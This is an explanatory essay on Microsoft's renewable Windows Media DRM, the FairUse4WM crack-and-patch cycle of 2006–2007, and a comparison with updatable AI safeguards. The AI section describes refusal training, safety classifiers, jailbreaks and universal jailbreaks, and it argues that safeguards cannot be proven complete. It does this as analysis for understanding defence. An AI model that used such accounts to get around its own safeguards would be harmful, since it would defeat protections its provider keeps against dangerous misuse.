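# Renewable DRM and updatable AI safeguards: can protection that is expected to break be repaired fast enough?

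## Why a protection system would be built to be repaired

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that controls what a buyer or subscriber can do with a digital file, such as how many times a song will play and on which computers. Microsoft built a DRM system into Windows Media, its software for playing music and video, in 1999. In August 2006, a program that stripped the protection from Windows Media files, called FairUse4WM, began to circulate. Marcus Matthias, a senior product manager at Microsoft, responded in a statement printed in *Microsoft’s DRM Lock a Bit Rusty*, an article on the news site internetnews.com. He wrote that Microsoft had long held that no DRM system "is impervious to circumvention", and that the companies that supplied the music and video knew this. Microsoft had therefore designed Windows Media DRM to be renewable, he said, so that it could refresh the system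 after a break.

A protection system is renewable if its owner can replace a broken part without replacing the whole. The idea has come back with artificial intelligence. Companies that offer AI models over the internet add safeguards against harmful use. They now say, much as Matthias said of DRM, that people will find ways around these safeguards and that the company will update them when that happens.

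Microsoft expected its DRM to be cracked, and it moved fast when that happened. The technology site Engadget reported on the cracking tool FairUse4WM on August 25, 2006. Three days later Microsoft released an update to the component that the tool had defeated, according to an email to its licensees that Engadget reprinted in *Microsoft already on their way to patching FairUse4WM* (2006). A new version of the tool soon got past the update. On September 7 Microsoft emailed the licensees again, promising to use the system's "built-in renewability features" a second time and adding that it had "teams working around the clock"; Engadget published that email in *Microsoft now patching for FairUse4WM 1.2* (2006). At the time Microsoft normally held its security fixes until the second Tuesday of each month, even if Windows users stayed exposed in the meantime. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2006)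 argued in *Microsoft and FairUse4WM* that the difference came down to money, because a hole in Windows cost Microsoft little, while a hole in the DRM threatened its dealings with the record labels.

Jonathan Usher, a director in Microsoft's consumer media technology group, made the same argument in July 2007, when a third version of the tool was out. He said in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Copy Protection Cracked Again* that Microsoft had known "at the start" that no DRM would be unbreakable. He said the company had a full-time team to deal with breaches and had designed the system so that it could be changed quickly, but he did not say how long the next repair would take.

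Microsoft's engineers were planning for their DRM to be broken six years before FairUse4WM. In a patent application of March 2000, which became Peinado, Venkatesan and Davis's *Producing a new black box for a digital rights management (DRM) system* (2008), they wrote that no software device is totally secure. The date makes this more credible than the same statement made after a break, when a company has an obvious motive to say it never expected its protection to hold. The engineers reasoned that an attacker is less likely to have broken a recently updated "black box", the module that does the decrypting on the user's computer, than an old one. The seller's server would therefore check the module's version number and issue nothing to an outdated one until the user upgraded. They suggested that "current" might mean less than a month old or fewer than 200 decryptions, so a module would expire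 whether or not anyone had reported a break.

Companies don't always sell what they patent, but Microsoft's product did contain such a module, the individualized blackbox component (IBX). Microsoft's instructions to software developers, *Windows Media DRM Individualization Best Practices* (2004), explain how a computer could download newer versions of the IBX as they came out.

### The key is on the buyer's computer

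The engineers were pessimistic for a reason largely unrelated to the quality of their code. Encryption normally protects a message between a sender and a receiver from a third person who intercepts it. Even if the interceptor knows the method and has the scrambled message, they cannot read it without the key. A key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, about 3 × 10^38, which is far too many to try.

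DRM cannot rely on this, because the receiver and the attacker are the same person. Cory Doctorow, a novelist then working for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made this argument to Microsoft's research staff in June 2004 in *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (Doctorow, 2004). He said that the seller wants the customer to watch the film and so must give the customer the scrambled film, the method of unscrambling it and the key.

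In Windows Media, the seller encrypted a song with a content key, the secret number that also decrypts it. The encrypted file could be distributed freely because nobody could play it without that key. A customer who paid received a license, a separate file from the seller's server that contained the content key and the rules for using it. The content key in the license was encrypted so that only the black box on that customer's computer could recover it. But the black box needed its own key to do this, and that key was also on the customer's computer. Encrypting that key too would only require another key. However many layers are added, the computer always has one key it can use without needing another, and it must also hold the decrypted music while the song plays.

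A DRM system hides its key on a computer that the customer owns. The customer can examine the programs on it for as long as they like and start again after every failure. They never have to try 10^38 keys, because the right one is already on the computer. Steve Jobs, then the head of Apple, which ran a rival DRM system called FairPlay, wrote in *Thoughts on Music* (2007), "There is no theory of protecting content other than keeping secrets." He said that nobody had ever built a DRM system without a hidden key, and that a company relying on one had to keep replacing it with secrets that were harder to find.

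Software can make the search slow. Microsoft obfuscated its DRM component, rewriting the program so that it worked as before but was very hard for a person to follow. Nobody can say in advance how long obfuscation will delay an attacker. Doctorow told his audience that DRM systems are broken in minutes or days and only rarely last for months, though this was a campaigner's generalization and he gave no count.

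This is also why a DRM break differs from an ordinary software bug, which is a mistake that a programmer may be able to fix for good. The key is on the customer's machine by design, because the song would not play without it, so a patch can move the key or disguise it better but cannot remove it. Schneier (2006), in *FairUse4WM News*, called DRM "fundamentally an impossible problem" for this reason and expected an endless cycle of cracks and fixes to be normal.

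A chip can hide a key much better than a program can, but Microsoft shipped Windows Media DRM with every copy of Windows, and it had to work on the ordinary PCs that people already owned. Doctorow's second argument applies to chips too. Most people who want an unprotected copy do not need to break the protection themselves, because they only need to find a copy, or a tool, from somebody who did.

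### What the record companies wanted

Although the secret was bound to come out, Microsoft built the system because the owners of the music insisted. Mike McGuire, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told internetnews.com that companies would get no licenses from the music labels without DRM. Microsoft wanted the Windows PC to become a home entertainment device and feared that the labels would work against it, for instance by selling CDs that would not play on a computer. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft named content owners as the system's main customers in *A Closer Look at Windows Media DRM* (2005). In *Windows Media Technologies*, published in Microsoft's developer magazine, Pruneda wrote that consumers do not want DRM and that the consumer is both the system's user and the person it guards against.

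Microsoft could not honestly promise the labels protection that would never be broken, so it could only promise to repair it. A system that relied on one permanent secret would have been worth a good deal until the first break and almost nothing afterwards. The film studios had found this with the scrambling scheme on DVDs, which nobody could renew.

The labels seem to have accepted that FairPlay might be broken, provided that Apple repaired it quickly. According to Jobs, Apple's contracts with the four largest music companies, which controlled over 70% of the world's music, gave it "only a small number of weeks" to fix a breach before a label could withdraw its entire catalog from the iTunes store. Jobs conceded that FairPlay had suffered a few breaches and said that Apple had repaired each one and met its commitments. Speed of repair had also shaped Microsoft's plans before FairUse4WM existed.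 According to Directions on Microsoft's *Why Do Digital Media DRM In-House?* (2005), Microsoft wrote its own DRM instead of licensing someone else's partly because a slow response by an outside supplier might lead content owners to bypass the PC altogether.

Jobs thought that even one company would struggle to keep such a promise. A repair meant putting new secrets into the store, the music program and the portable players, quickly and in coordination, on tens or hundreds of millions of machines. He considered this "near impossible" with several companies involved. He had an interest in saying so, because it was his argument against licensing FairPlay to competitors, as European critics were pressing Apple to do. But the difficulty was real for Microsoft, which licensed its system to other companies and had to coordinate every update with them.

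Pruneda's article gives the most careful account of what Microsoft hoped to achieve, and it contains no promise to prevent every break. She set a different goal for each of three kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | What they do | Goal of the DRM system |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Copies files and installs cracked programs, without trying to break anything | Stop them |
| Skilled | Understands software but has no commercial motive | Make an attack harder and more expensive |
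| Professional | Breaks DRM for profit and can pay for help | "Minimize the scope of breaks" and limit the money in them |

One way to limit the scope of a break was to make the module on each computer different. Microsoft's documentation, *Requiring Individualized Players*, presented this as a way to confine an attack to one computer. It didn't stop FairUse4WM, a tool that let naive attackers use a skilled attacker's work on their own PCs, even though each PC had its own module. Since Microsoft had failed to confine the break to a few machines, it had to rely on repairing it quickly.

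### Safeguards on AI models

AI companies reached a similar position from a different starting point. A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to answer written requests. The knowledge that makes it useful to a chemistry student could also help someone make a poison, and its provider wants to help the student without helping the poisoner. Any measure meant to achieve this is a safeguard, or safety layer.

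AI developers rely mainly on two kinds of safeguard. In refusal training, they train the model to decline harmful requests by giving it many examples and adjusting it until it usually refuses such requests. This produces a strong tendency to refuse, but the tendency is spread through the same billions of numbers that hold everything else the model has learned, so no one can read through it and check it like a list of forbidden topics. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that examines the user's request, the model's answer or both, and estimates how likely they are to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the provider's software blocks the exchange. A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives.

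A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example by disguising what a request is for. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and it worries providers more because one person does the difficult part and others can reuse the result. FairUse4WM worried Microsoft for much the same reason.

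Nobody can prove that an AI safeguard is complete, even though it has no hidden key for an attacker to extract. A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and "never gives harmful help" is not exact. Whether an answer does harm depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. For example, a nurse and a poisoner can use the same words to ask how a toxin works.

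Even if everyone agreed on which requests were harmful, the provider could not test them all. Language models read text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible sequences of 50 tokens, which is only two or three sentences. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test, and a harmful request can appear in any language, in any wording, or in pieces over several messages. For some image-recognition systems, researchers have avoided testing every case by proving that no change below a certain numerical size can alter how the system classifies a given picture. Language has no comparable measure of change, because one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

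That leaves testing on samples. If a safeguard stops all of 10,000 independent test attacks, its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. But this bound holds only for attacks drawn from the same source as the test, and people looking for jailbreaks try to find attacks that the testers did not think of.

A provider could close every gap by blocking every request, just as a record company could sell a file that no machine will play, but few customers would pay for either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accordingly said that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The case against perfect AI safeguards is weaker than the case against perfect DRM, because the key to a protected song is certainly on the buyer's computer, while the argument about AI safeguards shows only that nobody can rule out a gap. Some safeguards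 might in practice hold against everyone who tries to break them.

### Whether repair is enough

Once a company accepts that its protection will be broken, its main concern is how long each break lasts. The exposure window is the time from when a working circumvention exists until the company blocks it. If these windows were short and far apart, the protection would be decent. If attackers need less time to find the next break than the company needs to repair the last one, the protection is broken more of the time than it works, however diligent the repair team. Schneier thought in 2006 that Microsoft was playing a losing game. Usher, a year later, did not expect the labels to lose patience with it. The first question is therefore whether the company can repair breaks faster than attackers find new ones.

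The second question is whether it matters if repairs sometimes come too late. There is a good case that it mattered little for music. Jobs pointed out that online stores sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs in 2006, while the record companies themselves sold over 20 billion on CDs without protection, so a few weeks of broken DRM added little to what anyone could already copy. By May 2007 EMI, one of the four big record companies, had begun to sell its catalog through iTunes without DRM. An AI provider can make the same argument about answers that are also in a library book, but not about the rare answers that the strictest safeguards exist to block, which would give someone a dangerous ability they could not have got elsewhere.

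## How Windows Media DRM replaced a broken component

Microsoft kept the song, the license, and the program that decrypted the song separate on the customer's computer. After a crack, Microsoft could replace the program without changing the songs or licenses. This made repair practical but also limited what a repair could achieve.

### One song, from the shop to the player

Suppose an online shop wants to sell a song. The shop shares a secret number, the license key seed, with the license server, the computer that will issue licenses for the song. According to Microsoft's *Programming Reference*, the seed is a random value at least 5 bytes long. The shop also gives the song a key ID, a unique label that anyone may see. Its packaging software calculates the content key from the seed and the key ID, encrypts the song with that key, and writes the key ID and the license server's web address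 into the file's header. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Windows Media DRM*, the web address stays readable on a computer without a license. The player needs this address to find out where to get a license.

With this method, the license server can recalculate each song's content key from the label, so nobody has to send it a separate key for every song. But anyone who discovers the seed can calculate the key to every song that the shop packaged with it. Peinado and colleagues wrote in their patent that the company had to expect somebody to discover the seed, and they suggested changing it often, perhaps every day, week or month.

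The customer can now download the song or copy it from a friend, but cannot yet play it. When they press play, the DRM software searches the computer for a valid license. If it finds none, it sends a request to the address in the header, along with the header and some information about the computer. The license server calculates the content key, encrypts it for that customer's black box, puts it into a license with the shop's rules, signs the license and sends it back.

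According to Microsoft's *Generating Licenses*, the rules cover whether the customer may play or copy the song, whether they may back up the license, when it expires, and what level of security the player must have. Since the rules are in the license, the shop can change them without changing the song. Microsoft's *Understanding How Windows Media Rights Manager Works* gives the example of a shop that emails people a new song with a license for ten plays, then issues an unlimited license for the same file to anyone who buys the song.

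The last stage, as Peinado and colleagues describe it, takes place inside the IBX, or black box. The black box first uses its private key to recover the content key from the license. It then checks the signatures on the song and the license. The license rules may be encrypted with the content key, in which case the DRM software needs that key to read them. The black box decrypts the song and passes it to the player only after it has checked the rules.

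The black box therefore has the content key before anything has checked whether the customer may play the song. The engineers noted that it could decrypt the song immediately, and that the license server depended on it not doing so. Microsoft's product may not have followed the exact order in the patent, but any DRM program on an ordinary PC has the same weakness. The rules in a license restrict the customer only as long as the program that reads them works as intended.

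### Why the cracks left the ciphers alone

In the license protocol that Microsoft published, the server encrypts the license data with RC4, a fast cipher that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The server then encrypts the RC4 key with elliptic-curve encryption, which uses a public key to encrypt and a matching private key to decrypt.

The content key was only 7 bytes (56 bits) long, which is short by current standards, but it still has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values. A computer that tried a million of them a second would need about 2,300 years to try every possible key for one song.

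The people who cracked Windows Media DRM used tools that interfered with the IBX as it ran and took either the content key or the decrypted music from the computer's memory. They did not need to attack the ciphers because the correct key was already on the computer, so stronger ciphers would not have helped Microsoft. It had to change the program that the tools had been written to attack.

### Making a component for one computer

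Every PC with Windows Media software started with a standard DRM component. Its code was the same on every PC, but it generated a unique pair of keys the first time it ran. Microsoft told developers in 2004 that individualization replaced this component with an IBX whose code was also unique to the computer.

Peinado and colleagues explain how a server could produce a different program for every customer. The server runs a master copy through a tool similar to a code optimizer, except that it rearranges the program at random rather than to make it run faster. Every version does the same job by a different route, so an attacker who has traced the route to the secret in one version cannot simply follow it in another. The tool also leaves gaps in the program, preferably in different places each time. A second tool writes a secret into the gaps, along with a hardware ID that identifies the customer's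 computer. The ID might come from the processor's serial number or from details such as the size of the hard disk.

An IBX copied to another computer detected that the hardware was wrong and would not decrypt anything. The random rearrangement was meant instead to prevent what the engineers called "Break Once Run Everywhere".

FairUse4WM still ran on many people's PCs. The cracking tools typically worked on any computer that had the version of the IBX they were written for, and rarely worked on other versions. Presumably the copies within a version were similar enough, despite their different layouts, for one program to attack them all. In practice, then, a new version of the IBX stopped a tool, and the differences between customers' copies hardly mattered.

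Honest customers already had licenses whose content keys were encrypted for the old IBX. A new IBX with only new keys would have made every song they had bought unplayable, and few people would have accepted such an upgrade.

The patent's solution is a key file that accompanies the black box. When a computer requests a new black box, it sends the old key file to Microsoft's server. The server opens the file with a master key that only it has, adds the new keys to the old ones, and encrypts the whole set so only the new black box can read it. Microsoft's instructions to developers are less detailed but confirm that re-individualization updated a configuration file so that customers could still use licenses from earlier versions.

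This also meant that a repair did not change the music a customer already had. Each song stayed encrypted with the same content key, and the old license still contained that key. Re-individualization could replace only the program and the key used for future licenses.

### Getting the customer to upgrade

Publishing a new IBX was not enough, because it played the same music as the old one and customers had no reason to want it. The shop gave them a reason by refusing their next license until they installed it.

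To do this, the license server needed the version number of the customer's IBX. Each IBX had a security version, such as 2.4.0.1. The first two numbers were the version of the component, and an odd number at the end meant the computer had been individualized. The player sent this information with every license request. According to Microsoft's *Detecting Client Versions and Capabilities*, shops could read it in a digitally signed form that a customer could not alter. In the patent, an outside authority signs a certificate that contains the black box's version number and public key, so a customer with an old black box cannot claim to have a newer one.

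The server then compared the customer's IBX version with a minimum. This was either the version the shop had written in the song's header when packaging the file or the latest version that Microsoft recommended. If the customer's version was too old, the server would not generate a license. According to Microsoft's *Individualizing DRM Applications*, the company's license software also refused, as a matter of policy, computers that still had the standard component.

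All of this depended on Microsoft raising the version number. In August 2006 it rushed out an update without doing so, and license servers could not detect which customers had installed it. In the email to licensees that Engadget published, Microsoft explained that raising the number would have delayed the release. The licensees objected, and Microsoft raised the number to 2.8 with its next update. It told them this in another email, printed in Engadget's *Microsoft claims successful patch against FairUse4WM 1.2* (2006).

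A license server could refuse a customer, but it could not install the new IBX on their computer. Microsoft's *Issuing Licenses Based on Client Version and Individualization Information* describes a workaround. The shop would send the customer to a web page containing a very small protected file that required the newer IBX. The player would open the file automatically, find that the installed IBX was too old, and offer the customer a "security upgrade". Once the customer had installed it, the shop could continue issuing the license. Microsoft also had its own website for this, which used a file containing one second of silence, and it warned that users should not mistake the lack of sound for an error.

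In 2004, the download was about 250 kilobytes and took over a minute on a dial-up modem, and installation took a few seconds more. The customer had to agree to the upgrade first. According to Microsoft's *DRM Individualization*, anyone who declined could still play unprotected files and protected files that did not require it.

Sometimes the customer agreed and the upgrade failed anyway. Microsoft warned developers that it could fail on office networks that blocked encrypted connections and on PCs set to the wrong date. Each copy of the version 10 DRM component could also be individualized only 20 times. That was plenty for occasional repairs, but the monthly expiry that Microsoft's engineers had suggested in their patent would have used up all 20 in less than two years.

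Re-individualization also needed a working Microsoft server. Microsoft deprecated its legacy DRM services in September 2024, and its *Deprecated features* warns that some functions will stop working once the company fully retires the services.

### The shops in between

Microsoft made the new IBX, but shops sold most of the music and ran the license servers, or paid somebody else to run them. Microsoft only recommended that the shops require the latest security version. A shop that did so risked losing a sale, or having to help a confused customer through an upgrade, to protect a record label's music. The labels had more reason to insist on the upgrade than the shops, and they could make it a condition of supplying their music.

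Each shop's license server kept its own list of the security versions it recognized. According to Microsoft's *Keeping the Registry Current on the Licensing Server*, a server with an outdated list would reject customers whose IBX was newer than any version on it. It would also keep issuing licenses to customers with old versions that an updated list would have blocked. Microsoft strongly advised shops to update the list automatically from its website.

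Even careful shops had to decide what to do about customers who could not upgrade yet, because Microsoft did not always have a new component ready for every version of Windows at once. When it strengthened the system in 2005, the update was at first available only for Windows XP. Microsoft's *Update for Windows Media Digital Rights Management-enabled players (891122)* left the choice to the shops. They could keep issuing licenses to computers that had no update available, which left the repair incomplete, or they could tell those customers to wait, which penalized them for a problem only Microsoft could fix.

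According to Directions on Microsoft (2005), shops often left licensing to a clearinghouse, a company that issued licenses on behalf of several shops. If a clearinghouse required the new IBX, the customers of all those shops would have to upgrade. This made coordination easier because Microsoft had fewer companies to persuade, though it still needed them to agree.

### Songs already on the computer

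Microsoft's *Refusing Licenses to Excluded DRM Components* describes a list of components known to be damaged. License servers could refuse licenses to computers that had a component on the list. A customer who was refused could not play new protected files, but "the player itself is not affected", and files they already had licenses for would still play.

Microsoft could also take the stronger measure of revoking a player. It published lists of player programs it knew to be compromised, and license servers included the latest list with the licenses they issued. The DRM software stored the list and checked it every time the customer played a protected file. According to Microsoft's *Revoking Applications By Using Revocation Lists*, a revoked player could not play any protected file, including those the customer had bought earlier. But the list arrived only with a new license, so it never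 reached customers who didn't request one.

Record labels and other content owners could also revoke their own music. The owner created an order that the license server included in every later license. When a customer's player opened any license containing the order, all the licenses for that owner's songs on the computer stopped working, as Microsoft's *Revoking Packaged Files* explains. The owner then had to encrypt the songs again with new signing keys and help customers get the new copies. This would have been a drastic response to a crack, because it would have interrupted every paying customer who received the order without affecting anyone who had already removed the protection from their songs.

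All of these measures relied on the DRM software on the customer's own computer to carry them out. Once someone had made an unprotected copy of a song, any ordinary player could play it without a license, so Microsoft and the label had nothing left to refuse or revoke.

### Why subscriptions gave more control

How well refusing a license worked depended on how soon the customer would need another one. Someone who had bought a song outright usually had a license with no expiry date. They would not face the requirement for a new version until they bought another song, or perhaps moved their collection to a new PC. If they did neither, they could keep the old IBX for years.

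Subscribers had to renew their licenses regularly. Microsoft's *Issuing Chained Licenses* gives the example of a service whose licenses expire after 30 days. If that service began requiring a new IBX, every subscriber who wanted to keep listening would have to upgrade within 30 days. If renewal dates were spread evenly, half of them would have to upgrade within 15 days.

At first, renewing a subscription like this meant issuing 10,000 new licenses to each customer every month. Version 10 of the system, released in 2004, avoided this with license chains. The service issued a permanent license for each song and a single root license with an expiry date, and a song would play only if the customer had both. The service had to renew only the root license each month. This was mainly a way to save time, but it also meant that if the service refused a new root license to a customer with an outdated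 IBX, the customer's whole library would stop playing when the old one expired.

Version 10 extended this control to portable players. According to Microsoft's *What's New*, it supported devices with secure clocks that customers could not turn back, so a subscription would also expire on a player that was not connected to a PC.

However, the labels had more to lose from a cracked subscription. A subscriber with a working crack could remove the protection from every song they downloaded before the next renewal, while a customer who bought songs one at a time could remove it only from songs they had paid for. In Microsoft's example, the subscriber could unlock up to 10,000 songs for the price of one month.

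## The record of cracks and patches, 2001 to 2009

As early as October 2001, Microsoft was promising to renew its DRM after a crack. That month, a programmer using the name Beale Screamer circulated a program that removed the protection from Windows Media songs, and Microsoft admitted on October 19 that it worked. Jonathan Usher, who defended the system again in 2007, said the company had expected hacks and "designed renewability into the system", according to Stereophile's *Microsoft's Copy Protection Cracked*.

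Out-Law News reported in *Microsoft's copyright protection software is cracked* that the program worked only on the newest version of the DRM, which shops had used for fairly little music, and only for people who already had a valid license. On October 30, however, *Hackers bypass Microsoft copy protection* (Goodwins, 2001) relayed a newspaper report that people in Hong Kong were routinely using the program to copy films, games and music videos from a local broadband service.

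Beale Screamer expected Microsoft to defeat the program and published its source code so that others could update it. For years, nobody seems to have succeeded. According to Cody Brocious, a programmer working on a new crack in April 2005, Microsoft's repair changed how the computer stored its keys. Brocious described his progress in a comment on the blog post *Napster's WMA DRM Cracked?* (2005). Derek Slater, who wrote the blog, reported in *Windows Media DRM Apparently Cracked, And No One Cares* (2006) that as far as he knew the project never produced a working crack.

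If so, one repair held for about three years, but Slater did not give Microsoft much credit for it. Buyers could burn a song to a CD and copy it back without protection, record it as it played, or find it on a file-sharing network, so few people had a reason to write a cracking program. Slater thought subscriptions had changed this a little. Subscribers could not burn their songs to a CD, and films were harder to re-record than music, so a working crack became more useful as these services grew.

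According to Hachman (2006), in *Microsoft To Issue Fix For DRM Stripper App*, someone calling themselves "lark" wrote a program in January 2005 that worked on version 10 of the DRM. Microsoft released an update the following month. The timing suggests a response, but Microsoft said only that the update made the system more robust and added integrity checks, and Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Updates Media Player to Thwart Spyware Threat*, reported it as a defense against spyware. The files for Windows XP date from January 28 and some of those for older versions of Windows from April 19, so the owners of older PCs waited about two months longer. Hachman wrote in August 2006 that people had been cracking version 10 with lark's program ever since it appeared, so the update does not seem to have ended its use.

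### Three versions in six weeks

FairUse4WM gave lark's program a graphical interface and extended it to version 11 of the DRM. Its author, known only as viodentia, said the purpose was to let people make fair use of music they had bought, but FairUse4WM worked equally well on rented music.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| August 19, 2006 | Viodentia posts FairUse4WM | |
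| August 28 | Microsoft releases its first patch | 9 |
| September 2 | Version 1.2 gets past the patch | 5 |
| September 19 | Microsoft releases its second patch | 17 |
| By September 27 | Version 1.3 gets past the second patch | 8 at most |
| By November 13 | Windows Media Player 11 reportedly stops version 1.3, which still works with Player 10 | 47 at most |
| July 13, 2007 | A new tool works with Player 11 | About 8 months |
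| September 6, 2007 (uncertain) | Microsoft releases another IBX | 55 |

The first patch was quick but incomplete. Microsoft had not raised the version number, so shops could identify a repaired computer only by running code on the customer's PC to read the component's build number, according to the email that Engadget published. A shop that sold music through a web page had no easy way to do this. It could either send every customer through re-individualization or keep issuing licenses without knowing who still had the broken component.

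Some customers could not get the patch. Microsoft had none ready for programs built on the older 9 Series of its media software, or for PCs running the latest update of Windows XP Media Center Edition. That edition was made for PCs connected to a television, so the computers without a patch included the home entertainment machines that Microsoft most wanted the labels and studios to trust.

Version 1.2 arrived that Saturday, five days after the patch. It also worked on version 9 files and on files for the test release of version 11, so Microsoft had a larger problem than before the patch.

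The second patch took much longer. Microsoft told its licensees on September 7 that it was working on one, and in the middle of the month Marcus Matthias still could not estimate when it would be ready (Gillespie 2006, *Microsoft protecting its media*). Microsoft's later email gives the release date as September 19, so Schneier seems to have been mistaken when he wrote on his blog that the patch had come out on September 7.

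That email, which Engadget also published, came from Joseph Jones, whose title was breach response program manager. Jones wrote that the new component "thwarts all currently known versions" of the tool. Shops could now detect it remotely, as they had asked, but the 9 Series software and Media Center still had no patch of their own. To close the hole, Jones suggested that shops encourage Media Center owners to install a beta version of Windows Media Player 11.

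Matthias avoided promising that the repair would last. He told Borland (2006), in *Microsoft sues over source code theft*, that he hoped it would "do something to impede this circumvention", and said the contest was not quite the cat-and-mouse game people made it out to be. On September 27, the day after Borland's article appeared, Block (2006) reported in *Viodentia responds to Microsoft, releases FairUse4WM 1.3* that viodentia had already defeated the new component. Block dated the component to September 23, four days after the date in Microsoft's email, so version 1.3 took viodentia between four and eight days.

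### What money could speed up

Schneier (2006), in *Quickest Patch Ever*, used the first patch as evidence that companies repair what costs them money. He acknowledged that Microsoft's monthly schedule for security fixes let the company test patches together, let users plan for them, and was cheaper than releasing each patch separately. But he pointed out that no customer had asked for the DRM fix, because no customer thinks of being able to play a song on another computer as a security problem.

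Microsoft's email to its licensees fits his account. The company assured them that "consumers are not at risk in any way" and then described the updates as critical.

Still, the three days that impressed Schneier are the most favorable measure of Microsoft's response, because they start from Engadget's report on August 25. By then the tool had been public for six days, and lark's less convenient program for more than a year and a half. Microsoft seems to have hurried once a crack was easy to use and in the news, which is also when the record labels would have started asking about it.

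The second patch is harder to explain by incentives. Microsoft had as much money at stake as in August, was more embarrassed, and had people working around the clock, yet it still needed 17 days. Money could make the repair a priority, but the engineers then had to change the component in a way that would withstand an attacker who had just beaten their previous attempt. The quick patch had also gone out without the version number that shops needed, the kind of mistake a company has time to catch on a slower schedule.

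### Sky takes its films down

By September 9, before the second patch was released, the British broadcaster BSkyB had suspended film downloads on its Sky by Broadband service, which used Microsoft's DRM. According to MarkJ's *Sky Suspends Broadband Movies* (2006), Sky called this a precaution after Microsoft said it was working on an update. Customers lost access to all films and some sports programs. In a notice to customers, reprinted in informitv's *Microsoft Windows Media copy protection broken* (2006), Sky apologized and attributed the interruption to "an essential update" to the security system.

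Other companies had the same information and chose differently. Amazon opened a video download store that month, before the second patch was out. Gillespie listed the store among the services whose files the tool could unlock. Napster kept its subscription service running. Its chief technical officer, Bill Pence, told Borland that renewability was one of the great features of Microsoft's DRM and that Napster could install updates "with minimal impact on users".

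Sky may have been more worried about the film studios, or had less to lose by closing for a few weeks. It was used to hardware protection, since pay-television companies generally put their security in the set-top box, and its large television business did not depend on downloads. The suspension doesn't seem to have hurt the download service for long. According to Digital Lifestyles' *Sky Anytime on PC*, customers downloaded a million films in the service's first year, at £3.95 each, though the total might have been higher without the interruption.

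Sky closed the service at least ten days before Microsoft had a repair. This stopped people from using the crack on any more of Sky's films, but it also stopped all honest customers from watching them.

### The hunt for viodentia

By mid-September, Microsoft's lawyers were also threatening websites that hosted the tool, and by the end of the month they had sent "dozens" of letters, according to Borland. On September 22 the company sued ten unidentified "John Does" in federal court in Seattle. It sought a permanent injunction and put its losses at more than $75,000, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Sues FairUse4WM Developers*.

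Microsoft sued for ordinary copyright infringement, claiming that FairUse4WM contained code from Microsoft's software kit for developers. It did not sue under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 US law that forbids making or distributing tools for breaking DRM, though that would have been the obvious basis for a lawsuit. Bonnie MacNaughton, a Microsoft attorney, told Borland that somebody had stolen the company's intellectual property and used it to build the tool, which would explain how viodentia had beaten the first patch so quickly.

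Viodentia told Engadget this was untrue and called the lawsuit "a fishing expedition to get identity information". Writing in a Columbia law review, McMillan, Sharpe and Adler (2006, *Microsoft's war waged with FairUse4WM*) took a similar view of Microsoft's motive. They explained that the act lets a copyright owner demand a user's identity from an internet provider only in a case of copyright infringement. A claim about breaking DRM would not have given Microsoft that power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thought the copyright claim might be weak if viodentia was telling the truth.

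Judge John Coughenour let Microsoft seek records from Yahoo and Google, and then from the internet provider for any relevant address in those records. He gave the company 120 days to name somebody. Microsoft never did, and it dropped the lawsuit in April 2007.

McMillan and colleagues expected the letters to websites to work better than the lawsuit, at least against sites within reach of American courts. But they doubted that legal action would remove the tool from the internet. In 2001 a US appeals court had upheld an order forbidding a magazine publisher to post or link to DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, yet anyone could still find the program five years later.

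### The quiet months

Schneier wrote about the contest again after version 1.3 appeared, and took it as support for his view that DRM was an impossible problem. He said that anyone who wanted proof that technical DRM was doomed should watch the story unfold, and that if Microsoft had any chance of winning, it was in court.

Later events did not fit his prediction very well. Viodentia released no version 1.4. In July 2007, BetaNews' *Windows Media DRM Cracked, Again* described an earlier period in which Microsoft had "seemingly" stopped new cracks as a win for the company.

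The win was smaller than that suggests. In a note added to McMillan and colleagues' article on November 13, 2006, Engadget's editors wrote, based on what they called scattered reports, that the final version of Windows Media Player 11 apparently stored its keys in a new way that version 1.3 of the tool could not handle. Seven weeks after its release, the tool still worked for people with Player 10. The editors had also heard that somebody other than viodentia had got past the new player. So the quiet period lasted about eight months and applied at most to PCs with Player 11, and even on those there may have been a crack that never became widely known.

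The public record doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to Microsoft's engineers. The new key storage may have been difficult to defeat. The lawsuit may have frightened viodentia, even though it never identified anyone. People who kept Player 10 still had a tool that worked, so there was less demand for a new one. More than one of these explanations could be true.

Eight months without a convenient crack on new PCs was valuable to a record label, because a subscriber who upgraded to Player 11 could not easily keep a whole catalog for the price of one month. Schneier was right that no patch would be the last, but Microsoft had told the labels as much from the beginning. It had offered only to keep the protection working most of the time, and Schneier's argument does not settle whether a company can do that.

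Slater had worried about this interpretation before the second patch existed. In *Previewing Lessons Learned From FairUse4WM* (2006), he warned that forced upgrades or new services and devices might stop the tool from working, and that parts of the music industry would then see a victory for DRM. He thought this was the wrong test, because most people who wanted an unprotected song could get one without cracking anything. A patch that held would therefore stop very little copying, while the restrictions would keep driving away customers who might have paid for a subscription to unprotected files.

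### The crack of July 2007

On July 13, 2007, someone called "Divine Tao" announced a new tool on the forum where viodentia had first posted. It recovered keys from Microsoft's newest IBX for the existing version of FairUse4WM to use. According to BetaNews, it worked on Windows Vista, and with songs from Microsoft's Zune store and films from the Vongo service. Counting viodentia's version 1.3, it was at least the fourth version of the program, although Redmond Channel Partner described it as the third.

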